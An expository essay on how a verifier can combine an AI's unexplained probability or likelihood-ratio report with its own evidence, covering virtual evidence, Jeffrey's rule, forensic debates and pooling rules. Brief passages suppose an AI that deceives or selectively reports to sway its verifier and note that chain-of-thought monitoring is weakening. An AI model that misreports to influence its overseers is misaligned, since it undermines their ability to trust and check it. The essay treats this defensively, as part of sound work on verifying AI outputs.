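# Combining unverified AI reports with a verifier's own evidence without modelling how the reports were produced

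## What a verifier faces when the AI's reasons are hidden

People and programs often receive judgements from AI systems without being able to inspect the basis for them. An AI may put the chance of a flaw in some computer code at 80%, or report that something in the code favours a flaw by four to one, and give no reason that anyone could check. The AI's number or graded judgement is the *report*, and the person or system that receives it is the *verifier*. The verifier usually has some evidence already, and the problem is how to combine it with the report into one probability.

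Statisticians call this the expert problem, and they worked out the standard answer decades before language models existed. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented the first theory of consulting experts that fully agrees with the Bayesian view, on which a probability measures how strongly a particular person believes something. French described theIssue in its simplest form in *Calibration and the Expert Problem* (1986). A decision maker who knows little about what makes an event likely asks an expert for a probability, and must then choose their own. Valsecchi (2008), in *Learning from Experts*, contrasts this work with the game theory of expertise. Game theorists allow the expert to misreport, but assume that both sides agree on how probable each observation would be in each state of the world. Bayesian writers mostly assume that the expert is honest but drop the assumption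 of agreement, so the decision maker, like a verifier given only a number by an AI, cannot break that number down into the evidence behind it.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and a running example

Suppose a reviewer must judge whether a software patch (a small change to a program) has a security flaw, and 20% of similar patches do. This base rate is the reviewer's *prior*, the probability they assign before seeing evidence about this patch. The *odds* of a flaw are the probability that the patch has one divided by the probability that it doesn't, which is 0.20/0.80, or 1:4.

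The reviewer runs a scanning tool that gives a warning for 60% of flawed patches and 20% of sound ones, and it gives a warning for this patch. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the warning, this is 60/20 = 3. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio: 1:4 × 3 = 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or 43%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, the reviewer's *log-odds* start at −1.39, and the warning adds 1.10, giving −0.29.

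Now an AI examines the patch and reports a likelihood ratio of 4, without explanation. The quickest response is to multiply again by 4, which raises the odds from 3:4 to 3:1, or 75%. This *face-value update* treats the report as virtual evidence, meaning evidence represented only by its likelihood ratio.

### The report as a piece of data

Forensic scientists report likelihood ratios to courts, and many of them expect the court to multiply its prior odds by the reported ratio. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, call this practice a hybrid and a departure from Bayes' rule. The rule connects a person's prior odds with that same person's likelihood ratio, so it does not justify the recipient using the expert's ratio. The recipient has learned that this expert reported this number, and therefore needs a likelihood ratio for the event of that report. Assigning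 one is a judgement about someone else's judgement, which the probabilist Bruno de Finetti called "subjective squared".

Morris proposed treating the consultation of an expert as an experiment, with the expert's opinion as the result. Valsecchi describes how a decision maker would find the probabilities this requires. The decision maker imagines that an honest clairvoyant has told them the event will occur, and asks what they would then expect the expert to report. They then ask the same question supposing that the event will not occur.

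Suppose the reviewer can answer. Among patches with this warning, the AI reports 4 for 30% of the flawed ones and 15% of the sound ones. The report is then worth 30/15 = 2, whatever number the AI attached to it, and the reviewer's odds become 3:4 × 2 = 3:2. In probabilities:

P(flaw | report of 4) = (0.30 × 3/7) / (0.30 × 3/7 + 0.15 × 4/7) = 0.60

So the answer is 60%, and the face-value update is fifteen percentage points too high. A *full model of the report* contains a pair of percentages like this for every report the AI might make.

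Both an AI that exaggerates and an AI whose ratio is exactly right on average would produce such a gap between 4 and 2. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patches have a flaw, and the tool warns about 120 of the flawed patches and 160 of the 800 sound ones.

| Patches on which the AI reports 4 | Flawed | Sound | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool's warning | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| Without the warning | 4 | 16 | 20% |
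| All | 40 | 40 | 50% |

Someone without the tool would multiply the base-rate odds of 1:4 by 4 and get even odds, and half of the 80 patches do have a flaw. That person's probability is *calibrated*, which means that among claims given probability p, a share p turn out true. The reviewer with the tool gets the wrong probability from the same report because the AI mostly reports 4 on patches that the tool has also flagged. Perhaps both are triggered by the same suspicious function call, which the reviewer has already counted in reaching 43%. Multiplying by 3 and then by 4 requires *conditional independence*, which means that once the truth of the claim is fixed, one piece of evidence gives no information about the other. That condition fails here, since among flawed patches the AI reports 4 on 30% of those with a warning and on 5% of those without.

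French suggested that calibration cannot usefully be defined independently of the decision maker. These counts support that view, since the same 4 is right for one user and too high for another. According to Valsecchi, Lindley defined an expert as probability-calibrated if the decision maker would adopt the expert's opinion as their own. French called the extreme case a "yes-man", an expert who only repeats what the decision maker already thinks but may still shift the decision maker's opinion by doing so.

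To put a price on the error one needs a *proper scoring rule*, a score for probabilities whose expected value is best when the reporter states its actual probability. The *Brier score* is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A forecast of 75% for a patch that proves flawed scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. The *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same forecast scores −ln 0.75 = 0.29. Lower is better on both. These are the averages over the 60 patches with a warning and a report of 4:

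| What the reviewer does | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the report | 43% | 0.269 | 0.732 |
| Takes it at face value | 75% | 0.263 | 0.727 |
| Uses the full model | 60% | 0.240 | 0.673 |

Although the report is informative, the reviewer who takes it at face value and multiplies by 4 does barely better than the one who never asked the AI. On the logarithmic score, that reviewer gets less than a tenth of the available gain.

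### Why the percentages are often missing

All this assumed that the reviewer had the 30% and 15% figures. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg note that Bayes' rule requires prior probabilities about the other party's opinions, along with the corresponding likelihoods, and that "you might simply not have set these". A verifier who consults an AI is likely to be in that position, for several reasons.

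The most obvious problem is a short track record. Suppose the reviewer has 20 flawed and 20 sound patches from the past, all with this warning, and the AI reported 4 on six of the flawed patches and three of the sound ones. The report was twice as common among flawed patches, so the estimate is 2, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 6.9. The report could therefore be slight evidence against a flaw, or stronger evidence for one than its face value of 4. With 200 of each and the same proportions, the interval shrinks to between 1.4 and 3.0. Collecting that many resolved cases (past cases in which the truth became known) takes time, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The figures also apply only to this tool's warning and this kind of patch.

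The verifier may also face questions it has never thought about. *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020) gives the example of a weather app that shows a 30% chance of a hurricane striking London on Thursday. Hardly anyone in London has a prior for the hurricane, let alone for the app showing 30% rather than 20%. Roussos thinks this is normal, because experts regularly discuss things that novices have never heard of. Bradley makes a similar point about wine in *Learning from Others*. Someone who knows little about wine can hardly say how likely a self-described expert is to pass a given judgement on a given bottle. Opinions about opinions can also be evidence, as can opinions about those, so the full Bayesian treatment requires people to be what Bradley calls "cognitive super-Humans".

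A Bayesian can reply that a rational agent may reach the right beliefs without calculating anything, just as people catch balls without doing trigonometry. Roussos takes this reply seriously. It may be enough if the theory only has to describe or grade good reasoners, but it is little help to a reviewer who sees a report of 4 and wants to know what to do with it.

A verifier with no track record for the AI might still study how it reached its conclusion, and guess from that how often it would reach the same one about a sound patch. This is becoming harder, because several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, as the UK AI Security Institute reported from its pre-release tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). One cause is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability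 across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that this ability improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text.

If a verifier has no data on the AI's reliability, the weight it gives a report depends on its starting assumption. Lund and Iyer give the example of a forensic examiner who declares that glass fragments on a suspect's clothing match a broken window. The recipient has never seen any data on the examiner's performance. The recipient assumes only that the examiner declares a match more often when there is one than when there is not, and treats every pair of rates that satisfies this as equally likely. The average rates are then 2/3 when there is a match and 1/3 when there is not, which gives the declaration a likelihood ratio of 2. If the examiner can show tests with a declared match in 95% of true cases and 5% of false ones, the ratio climbs towards 19 as the number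 of tests grows. The ratio of 2 comes from treating all those pairs as equally likely, which no fact about the examiner supports.

Lund and Iyer conclude that experts should hand over performance data and stop recommending ratios. A recipient who reasons as they advise ignores the report's literal meaning, and could work as well with "arbitrary units" as with a number. Roussos considers this a defect, because when a good forecaster reports 30%, one's own probability ought to be close to 30%, and the full model makes no special use of that figure. Roussos would allow people to treat an expert as calibrated even when they know the expert is not perfectly so, because they don't know in which direction the expert errs and would still expect to do better than with their own prior. Which approach is better depends on how good the expert is and how much the recipient already knows. Roussos's advice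 is hard to fault for a novice with a weather app. But the reviewer has a tool that overlaps with the AI, and the table of scores shows that little of the gain may be left in that case.

### What "without a model" can mean

The phrase covers three different predicaments, and a method that suits one may be useless in another.

A verifier may not know the *mechanism*, meaning how the AI gets from the patch to the number. This is the least serious gap. Lund and Iyer mention a laboratory technique for comparing glass that most jurors would not understand. A juror can still use the information that examiners using it made no mistakes in 100 blind tests. Similarly, if the reviewer's 30% and 15% come from a good record of resolved cases, the verifier can apply Bayes' rule without any theory of how the AI works.

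A verifier may instead have no *probabilities for the reports*. To use the report anyway, the verifier has to replace them with an assumption. The face-value update assumes that, among patches with this warning, the AI reports 4 four times as often on flawed ones as on sound ones. It doesn't specify whether the rates are 40% and 10% or 4% and 1%, which is why the method needs so little input. A pooling rule, which combines several probabilities for one claim into a single one, rests on different assumptions. Bradley proposes testing any such shortcut by checking whether ordinary Bayesian updating from some set of prior probabilities would have given the same answer.

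Passing the test does not make those probabilities reasonable, as an early example shows. Morris derived a rule that spares the decision maker from assessing complicated likelihoods. They multiply their own probabilities by a calibrated expert's and rescale the result. Clemen objected in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (1986) that the rule gives the decision maker no way to express how much the two assessments depend on each other. The decision maker has to calibrate the expert, and doing that properly requires the same work Morris wanted to avoid. In the running example, calibrating the AI's 4 for a reviewer who has already seen the warning means reducing it to 2, which requires knowing the 30% and the 15%, or at least their ratio.

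Finally, a verifier may be unwilling to make *any assumption about the reports*, because the AI might be careless, broken or out to deceive. What the reviewer has seen is then consistent with any probability of a flaw from 0 to 1. If the AI reports 4 on 30% of flawed patches and 15% of sound ones, the probability is 60%. If those rates are reversed, it is 27%, and if the AI never reports 4 on a sound patch, the flaw is certain. The verifier therefore has to rely on something it controls, such as drawing patches at random and checking them by hand. Random sampling makes the inference valid however the AI behaves. But it gives an estimate for the whole batch, such as the share of patches with a flaw, and not a probability for the patch on the screen.

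## Multiplying by a reported likelihood ratio

A reviewer who takes the AI's report at face value needs to know only their own odds and the reported likelihood ratio. This method comes from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks (diagrams for calculating with many related uncertainties). In 1988 Pearl proposed virtual evidence for situations in which people learn something but cannot say exactly what. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* describes virtual evidence as representing the outcome of an "ineffable learning experience" that bears directly on the claim. A reviewer with an unexplained report is in a similar position, except that the AI, not the reviewer, examined the patch.

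### How virtual evidence works

After the tool's warning, the reviewer gives a flaw a probability of 3/7 and no flaw 4/7. The reviewer then multiplies these by weights of 4 and 1, from the AI's ratio of 4:1, and gets 3/7 × 4 = 12/7 for a flaw and 4/7 × 1 = 4/7 for no flaw. These add up to 16/7 instead of 1, so the reviewer divides both by 16/7, which gives 75% for a flaw and 25% for no flaw. Weights of 0.40 and 0.10 would give the same answer, because the division removes any common factor.

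In an ordinary Bayesian calculation, the number one divides by is the probability of the evidence. Here it is only whatever makes the results add up to 1, and the reviewer never has to say how likely the AI was to report 4. The same recipe works for any number of possibilities H₁, H₂ and so on, with weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on:

P_new(Hᵢ) = λᵢ P(Hᵢ) / (λ₁ P(H₁) + λ₂ P(H₂) + …)

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, applies this to experts in the essay *Radical Probabilism* (2020). Someone owns an ancient artefact and wonders whether humans or aliens made it. A metallurgist runs tests that the owner does not understand, and judges that such results had a probability of 80% if the metal came from Earth and 20% if it did not. Demski assumes that ancient humans used only Earth metals and aliens only other ones, so this is a ratio of 4:1 for human origin. An anthropologist who has studied the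 style and the writing reports 1:2, which favours aliens. If the owner's prior odds are 3:1 for human origin, the result is

3:1 × 4:1 × 1:2 = 6:1

or about 86%. Demski multiplies the two reports because metallurgy and anthropology seem to supply unrelated kinds of information, and adds that both must also be independent of whatever lies behind the owner's prior.

In Demski's story, the anthropologist estimates that the artefact is half as likely to be human as alien, which could be either a likelihood ratio or the anthropologist's final odds. If those were final odds that already included a prior of 3:1 like the owner's, the likelihood ratio for the style and writing would be 1:6, and the answer would drop to 2:1, or 67%. Virtual evidence works only with the likelihood ratio, so a verifier has to find out which of the two an AI is reporting.

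### Jeffrey's rule and the order of reports

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had an earlier method for uncertain evidence. Someone glimpses a cloth in dim light and becomes 80% confident that it is red, without being certain of anything that would explain the 80%. *Jeffrey's rule* takes this new probability as the input and works out what else should change. If the experience moves claim A to probability c, then for any other claim B

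P_new(B) = c × P(B | A) + (1 − c) × P(B | not A)

*The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* explains that the rule applies when the experience does not change the probabilities conditional on A or on not-A, a condition philosophers call *rigidity*. Seeing the cloth may change the probability that it is red, but not what one would conclude from its being red.

Jeffrey's rule replaces the old probability of claim A with the reported one, so a reviewer who applied it to an AI's "80%" would end at 80% whether or not the scanning tool had given a warning. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) suggests that Jeffrey's rule is for correction, which replaces a probability that has turned out wrong, and Pearl's is for improvement, which adds a new consideration to the old ones. A reviewer with evidence of their own usually wants Pearl's rule.

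The two methods also differ when several reports arrive. In an invented example, one developer wrote a program's login and payment modules. An analyst gives each module a 50% chance of a flaw, and expects the two to be alike because the developer was either careful or careless. An AI then reports on each module. Under Jeffrey's rule, each report sets the probability of a flaw in its module to 80%. Under virtual evidence, each report is a likelihood ratio of 4, which on its own would raise the probability from 50% to 80%.

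| | Before | Jeffrey: login first | Jeffrey: payment first | Virtual evidence, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flawed | 40% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 84.2% |
| Only login flawed | 10% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Only payment flawed | 10% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| Neither flawed | 40% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| *Login flawed, in total* | 50% | 85.3% | 80.0% | 89.5% |
| *Payment flawed, in total* | 50% | 80.0% | 85.3% | 89.5% |

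When the login report comes first, it raises the probability of a flaw in the payment module from 50% to 68%, because the flaws tend to occur together. The payment report then raises it only from 68% to 80%, a likelihood ratio of 1.9 instead of the 4 needed to go from 50% to 80%. So whichever report comes second counts for less. With virtual evidence, each report multiplies the odds by 4 whenever it arrives, so the order doesn't affect the result.

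A single Jeffrey update is thus also a virtual-evidence update, with a ratio that depends on the probability before the update. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, analyse and unify the two methods, and ask whether successive revisions should give the same result in any order. When reports arrive in an arbitrary order, there seems to be no reason why they shouldn't. According to Demski, Jeffrey regarded the order dependence as a bug and used cases like this to argue for what is in effect virtual evidence. Jacobs sees a use for order dependence in models of the human mind, since the order in which people hear things does affect them.

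If the reports are incompatible, the order of Jeffrey updates can determine almost all of the result. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) works through a case in which a later Jeffrey update "overwrites" an earlier one, and suggests blending the two pieces of evidence and updating on them jointly as a possible remedy. Virtual evidence, by contrast, counts a repeated report twice. If the AI sends the reviewer the same reported likelihood ratio of 4 twice, and the reviewer multiplies twice, the odds rise from 3:4 to 12:1, or a probability of 92%. Repeating a Jeffrey update that sets the probability to 80% leaves it at 80%.

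Specialists don't always distinguish these calculations. Jacobs (2024), in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, put a question to about a hundred colleagues in AI and medical statistics. A disease affects 5% of people, and a test comes out positive for 90% of those who have it and 40% of those who don't. The question was how probable the disease is after two positive tests and one negative. Pearl's method multiplies the ratios 2.25, 2.25 and 1/6 to get 0.84, so the probability falls slightly, to 4.3%. The calculation that Jacobs associates with Jeffrey averages three separate updates and raises the probability to 7.3%. Seventeen people replied. Several used Pearl's method here and none used Jeffrey's, although some had used a Jeffrey-style calculation for a related question about the same tests. Jacobs explains that the Jeffrey style treats each test as if it were on a new person from the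 population. Three reports on a single patch are like three tests on a single person, so multiplying is the natural choice if the reports are independent.

### When face value is the full Bayesian answer

Virtual evidence gives the reviewer a way to use a likelihood ratio, but it doesn't show whether the AI's ratio is correct. The correct ratio is the one a full model of the report would supply. The AI's ratio can match it even when the reviewer knows neither of the two percentages that form the ratio.

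Let r be the reported ratio and let s range over everything the AI might have seen in a patch. Suppose that

- everything that would lead the AI to report r is in fact r times as probable in a flawed patch as in a sound one;
- what the AI sees is conditionally independent of the tool's warning;
- the AI and the reviewer mean the same thing by "flawed" and by "sound";
- once it is settled what the AI saw, the arrival and content of the report depend on nothing else that bears on the flaw or the warning.

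Then, adding up over every s,

P(report r | flaw, warning) = Σ P(report r | s) × P(s | flaw)

= Σ P(report r | s) × r × P(s | no flaw)

= r × P(report r | no flaw, warning)

The report is therefore r times as probable with a flaw as without one, so by Bayes' rule the reviewer should multiply the odds of a flaw by r. The reviewer doesn't need to know what the AI looks for, how often it finds it or how often it reports, because these factors appear in both probabilities and cancel. The reviewer does need some reason to accept the four assumptions, each of which can fail in a different way.

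**The ratio has to be correct.** An AI can be competent and still attach the wrong numbers to what it finds. Lund and Iyer imagine a glass examiner with test results on samples of known origin. The logarithms of the examiner's ratios average 8 when the fragments share a source and −12.5 when they do not, with a variance of 25 in both groups. If the logarithms are natural and follow normal distributions, a recipient with plenty of such data should use

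ln(own ratio) = 0.82 × ln(reported ratio) + 1.85

A report of 1, which at face value is no evidence, is then worth 6.3. If the average for shared sources had been 12.5 instead of 8, the formula would have returned every reported ratio unchanged. So test results can reveal correctness in this sense.

**The AI's evidence has to be independent of the reviewer's.** This condition fails in the running example, where the overlap with the tool reduces the report's likelihood ratio from 4 to 2. The ratio is also 2 when the tool gives no warning, because the AI then reports 4 on 5% of flawed patches and 2.5% of sound ones. Taking the report at face value therefore overstates the evidence whether or not the tool gives a warning. Full independence is not strictly necessary, since it would be enough if the warning changed the frequency of the report by the same factor for flawed and sound patches.

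**The AI and the verifier have to mean the same claim and the same alternative.** A ratio for one claim does not carry over to a related one. In an example from Pearl, a neighbour phones to say that a house alarm is ringing, and the owner wants to know whether there has been a burglary. Suppose the call is four times as probable when the alarm has rung as when it has not, and the alarm rings in 95% of burglaries and on 1% of other days. The call's likelihood ratio for a burglary is then (4 × 0.95 + 0.05)/(4 × 0.01 + 0.99), or about 3.7. An AI's ratio for "contains a suspicious pattern" would likewise mislead a reviewer who read it as a ratio for "has a flaw".

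The alternative hypothesis is easier to overlook, because "no flaw" covers many kinds of patch and the likelihood ratio depends on their mix. Suppose a certain pattern occurs in 40% of flawed patches, 40% of sound patches in an old coding style and 5% of other sound patches. An AI that expects one sound patch in seven to be in the old style will expect the pattern in 10% of sound patches, and correctly report a likelihood ratio of 40/10 = 4. But a reviewer who knows that the whole project is in the old style should use 40/40 = 1 and ignore the report, even though they agree with the AI about how often the pattern occurs in each kind of patch.

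In the essay *Bayes factors*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to Jeffrey's recommendation that people pass on their likelihood ratios for others to apply to their own odds. In Schwarz's example, a glimpse of a cloth multiplies one person's odds that it is blue by 8. Someone who suspects that the light in the room makes green things look blue should lower their odds when they hear about the same glimpse. The ratio doesn't depend on the sender's prior odds on blue, but it still depends on their other prior beliefs. Jeffrey restricted the advice to "others who accept your response to your experience", which keeps it correct, but a verifier who sees only the ratio has little basis for deciding whether to accept the response.

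As a partial remedy, Demski suggests that the metallurgist report how probable the test results are for each specific metal, which might be easier to judge than their probability for broad categories such as "metals from Earth". If the AI likewise reported 40%, 40% and 5% for the three kinds of patch, the reviewer could weight these figures by how common each kind is in the project.

**The report's arrival must carry no extra information.** The AI may stay silent about most patches, as long as its silence depends only on what it saw. The reported ratio misleads the reviewer if something else about the patch affects whether the report reaches them. Suppose a manager forwards the AI's reports mainly after customer complaints, passing on 60% of those about flawed patches and 30% of those about sound ones. The reviewer should then treat an otherwise correct ratio of 4 as 8. An AI that chooses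 what to report in order to influence the reviewer can do far more damage.

### The forensic dispute over borrowed ratios

Forensic scientists have argued about these assumptions as they apply in court. Lund and Iyer first objected to borrowed ratios in 2017, and they describe the replies in their later paper. Gittelson and colleagues agreed in 2018 that decision makers must assign their own ratios, but called the objection a straw man, saying that no one had argued otherwise. Lund and Iyer respond by quoting the forensic literature, including a 1992 recommendation by Robertson and Vignaux that an expert tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times".

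Aitken and Nordgaard, by contrast, openly defended the practice in 2018. They argued that a court using the expert's ratio reaches the same conclusion as a single person who had both the court's and the expert's information. Their proof assumed that the evidence is independent of what only the court knows. Lund and Iyer show that this assumption is not enough, because two pieces of evidence can be independent in general but closely related once the truth of the hypothesis is fixed. In their example, two fair coins land independently, but once someone learns that they landed the same way, the second coin determines the first.

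Aitken and Nordgaard's proof therefore requires conditional independence. It also requires that, given the evidence and the court's own information, nothing else the expert knows bears on the hypothesis. Lund and Iyer think the proof achieves little, since the borrowed ratio then "holds if we make the simplifying assumption that it holds". That seems too harsh, because one can often judge whether two bodies of evidence are related without putting a number on either, as with the metallurgist and the anthropologist. A laboratory that never hears about a suspect's alibi can more easily supply an independent ratio than one that does.

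Their objection to the expert's modelling choices is more fundamental. They describe a machine that tosses a coin eight times and gets five heads followed by three tails. Someone who assumes a fair coin gives the next toss a 50% probability of heads. Someone who considers every degree of bias equally likely beforehand gives 60%, and someone who assumes each toss may depend on the previous one gives 32.5%. All three have the same data and have applied Bayes' rule correctly. A likelihood ratio can depend on choices like these, and a recipient who borrows it accepts those choices without knowing what they were. Supporters of borrowing have also cited the statistician I. J. Good's proof that the weight of evidence can depend only on the likelihood ratio. But Good was considering a single judge using their own probabilities to weigh evidence, so the proof does not cover using someone else's.

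Even if Bayes' rule alone never entitles a recipient to use the sender's likelihood ratio, the recipient's own ratio could be the same. Lund and Iyer call such agreement "exceedingly coincidental at best", which may be right when a juror would dispute the expert's models. But a juror may find little to dispute in a simple test with well-known error rates, and so may arrive at much the same ratio as the expert.

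Bergstra (2016), in *Adams Conditioning and Likelihood Ratio Transfer Mediated Inference*, turns the practice into an explicit protocol. An expert calculates a ratio r from the expert's own probabilities, and tells the court both r and which evidence and hypothesis it concerns. The expert then confirms that the evidence is true. The court's new probability for hypothesis H is

r × P(H) / (1 + (r − 1) × P(H))

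which is another way of writing the face-value update. With r = 4 and P(H) = 3/7 it gives 75%. Between the messages and the formula comes a step that informal accounts leave out. The court must trust the expert enough to *prefer* the expert's figures to its own. Bergstra has the court replace its own probabilities for the evidence with the expert's, and only then apply Bayes' rule.

One of Bergstra's examples illustrates this replacement. A witness says that a defendant left in a green taxi. The town has 150 green taxis and 850 blue ones, and the court believes that witnesses in such conditions name the colour correctly 80% of the time. The testimony's likelihood ratio is therefore 80/20 = 4, and the probability that the taxi was green is 12/29, or 41%. If an expert then studies the lighting at the scene and reports a ratio of 9, the court should replace its 4 with 9, which gives 61%. It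 should not multiply by both, because both ratios concern the same testimony.

The reviewer has to make this choice without the information the court has. If the AI's ratio of 4 already reflects the tool's warning, the reviewer should drop their own ratio of 3 and multiply the base-rate odds of 1:4 by 4, which gives 50%. If the 4 concerns something entirely separate, the reviewer should multiply the base-rate odds by both ratios, which gives 75%. The reviewer can't tell from the number alone which case applies. Bergstra's protocol avoids this ambiguity by having the expert name the evidence. Much of it would also be removed if the AI told the reviewer only whether it had used the tool's output.

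Bergstra also considers a recipient who has never thought about the evidence, as is usual with an unexplained AI report. The recipient temporarily adds a proposition for that evidence, updates on it, and then uses Jeffrey's rule to carry the new probability of the hypothesis over to their other beliefs. Pearl's method can therefore supply the new probability of a flaw, and Jeffrey's rule can then adjust other probabilities, such as the probability that the next release will be late.

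### Updating on the message itself

A Bayesian may feel that virtual evidence is unnecessary, because the reviewer is certain that a message containing the number 4 arrived and could simply update on that. Readers of Demski's essay raised this point in the comments. One noted that updating on the neighbour's phone call as an ordinary event gives the same answer as Pearl's method, and that any probabilities for the call with and without the alarm will do if their ratio is right. Updating on the call doesn't require believing the caller. If the neighbour says she is 99% sure that the alarm rang, a listener who knows that she tends to exaggerate can use a smaller ratio than 99:1.

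Demski answers that the listener must then model everything that might come between the alarm and the message, including errors of perception, memory and transmission. Bayesian learning also has good guarantees only if the truth is among the possibilities the model covers, and no one's model covers everything that can go wrong. The critic replies that this adds "an extra channel effect or two" to what a Bayesian has to model anyway, but accepts the point about missing possibilities.

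Demski concedes that one can always introduce an event called "this update" and give it whatever probabilities produce the desired result. But Bayes' rule would then only describe a change already worked out by other means. Demski is mainly concerned with changes of mind that come from thinking longer, where there may be no event one could have assigned a probability beforehand. For instance, someone might apply a rule of thumb to a large number and become nearly certain that it is prime.

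That argument is weaker for a verifier, who has received a definite message from outside. Here the Bayesian critics are right that an update has to match the verifier's own likelihood ratio for this message, and Demski is right that a verifier can seldom work out that ratio from a model of the AI. But the verifier needs only the ratio, which is a single number. A reviewer who multiplies by 4 has in effect chosen 4 as their ratio. If they then learn that the AI reacts to the same function call as the scanning tool, they should choose a smaller ratio, even if they cannot say exactly how much smaller.

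## Using a reported probability

An AI may report a probability instead of a likelihood ratio. That probability combines what the AI found in the patch with what it assumed before looking. The reviewer wants only what the AI found, since they already have their own prior probability.

### Taking out the AI's starting point

By Bayes' rule, the AI's final odds are its prior odds times its likelihood ratio, so division recovers the ratio:

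likelihood ratio = reported odds / AI's prior odds

Suppose the AI reports an 80% chance of a flaw, which is odds of 4:1. If it began at 50%, or 1:1, the report is worth 4. If it began at the base rate of 20%, or 1:4, the report is worth 16. The reviewer's odds after the tool's warning are 3:4, so they end at 3:1 (75%) in the first case and 12:1 (92%) in the second. Other starting points spread the answers further:

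| AI's starting probability | Likelihood ratio behind "80%" | Reviewer ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76 | 98% |
| 20% | 16 | 92% |
| 43% | 5.3 | 80% |
| 50% | 4 | 75% |
| 80% | 1 | 43% |

In the last row, the AI's suspicion came entirely from its starting probability, so the reviewer learns nothing from the report. The reviewer can try to find out which row applies by asking the AI what probability it would give a patch it had not read. The recovered ratio must meet the same conditions as one the AI reports directly, including independence from the tool's warning.

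Dividing the reported odds by the prior odds is essential when the prior is extreme. Suppose someone rolls a die with a million sides and is 99.9% sure that it landed on 749,763. The reported odds are 999:1 and the prior odds are 1:999,999, so the division gives a likelihood ratio of about a billion, which takes the listener to 99.9%. A listener might instead use a ratio of about 1,000, because such a person is wrong about once in a thousand times. Multiplying the prior odds by 1,000 gives a probability of about 0.1%, so this listener would dismiss a report that is almost certainly right.

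The ratio is so large because the person was very unlikely to name this number by mistake. When they are wrong, they could name any of 999,999 wrong numbers, so they wrongly name 749,763 about once in a billion rolls. A ratio of 1,000 would be right for a machine that reports only whether the die shows 749,763 and is wrong once in a thousand times, whether it does or not. In a million rolls, that machine would give about a thousand false alarms and one correct alarm.

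### Multiplying odds

Pooling rules skip the division and combine the two probabilities directly. Elkin and Pettigrew find in their 2024 survey, *Opinion Pooling*, that no such rule works for every occasion, so a verifier needs to know when each one gives the right answer.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a rule they call *upco*, after the title (a credence is a degree of belief). If the reviewer's probability is p and the AI's is q, the new probability is

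pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The reviewer multiplies the two odds. With probabilities of 3/7 and 80%, this gives 3:4 × 4:1 = 3:1, or 75%. Upco treats the reported odds as a likelihood ratio, so this is the answer for an AI that began at 50%.

Upco combines two reports of 80% into 94%, which is higher than either. Easwaran and colleagues call this *synergy* and consider it a strength. If two people have separate grounds for suspecting a flaw, their combined grounds give more reason to suspect it than either person has alone. Easwaran and colleagues offer upco as a heuristic that gives the full Bayesian answer for many different sets of likelihoods, and do not claim that it suits every case.

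One of their examples shows that it can be hard to tell whether the grounds are separate. Two people can sort newly hatched chicks by sex but cannot explain how they do it. One is 70% confident that a chick is male and the other is 90% confident. If half of all chicks are male and the two people respond to different features, it is correct to multiply their odds, which gives 21:1, or about 95%. If they respond to the same feature, 95% is too high. Neither can say which feature they respond to, so they cannot tell whether 95% is right. A reviewer who has read the same code as an AI has the same difficulty.

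Upco also avoids the order dependence of Jeffrey's rule, for the same reason that virtual evidence does. Suppose someone pools their opinion on one claim with each of several people in turn, and each time uses Jeffrey's rule to adjust their other beliefs. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, show that upco is the only standard pooling rule for which the order never matters.

The rule's main fault appears when the common starting point is far from 50%. Two people each think that a fair die has a 1/6 chance of landing on six. Their odds are 1:5, and upco combines them into 1:25, or less than 4%, although neither has any evidence about the roll. The starting point has counted twice. If both parties began from the same prior π, the remedy is to divide it out once:

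new odds = reviewer's odds × AI's odds × (1 − π)/π

For the die, this gives 1:5 × 1:5 × 5 = 1:5, which is correct. For the reviewer and an AI that both began at 20%, it gives 3:4 × 4 × 4 = 12:1, the same 92% as before. The correction only prevents double-counting of the shared prior, so if the AI has also used the tool's warning, that evidence still counts twice.

### Geometric pooling

*Geometric pooling* multiplies the two odds and takes the square root, which is the same as averaging the log-odds. The reviewer's odds of 3:4 and the AI's odds of 4:1 give pooled odds of √3 ≈ 1.73, or a probability of 63%. Pooling two reports of 80% gives 80%.

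Its best-known formal support is a property called *external Bayesianity*. A pooling rule has this property if a panel of experts reaches the same final opinion whether its members merge their opinions before or after learning the result of an experiment. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, characterise all the rules with this property and give conditions under which the group's opinion is a geometric average.

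Suppose the reviewer and the AI both learn the result of a further test with a likelihood ratio of 3. If they pool first, they get odds of 1.73:1, which the test raises to 5.2:1. If they update on the test first, their odds become 9:4 and 12:1, and the square root of the product is again 5.2. Upco would give 9:1 in the first order and 27:1 in the second, because the second order counts the test twice.

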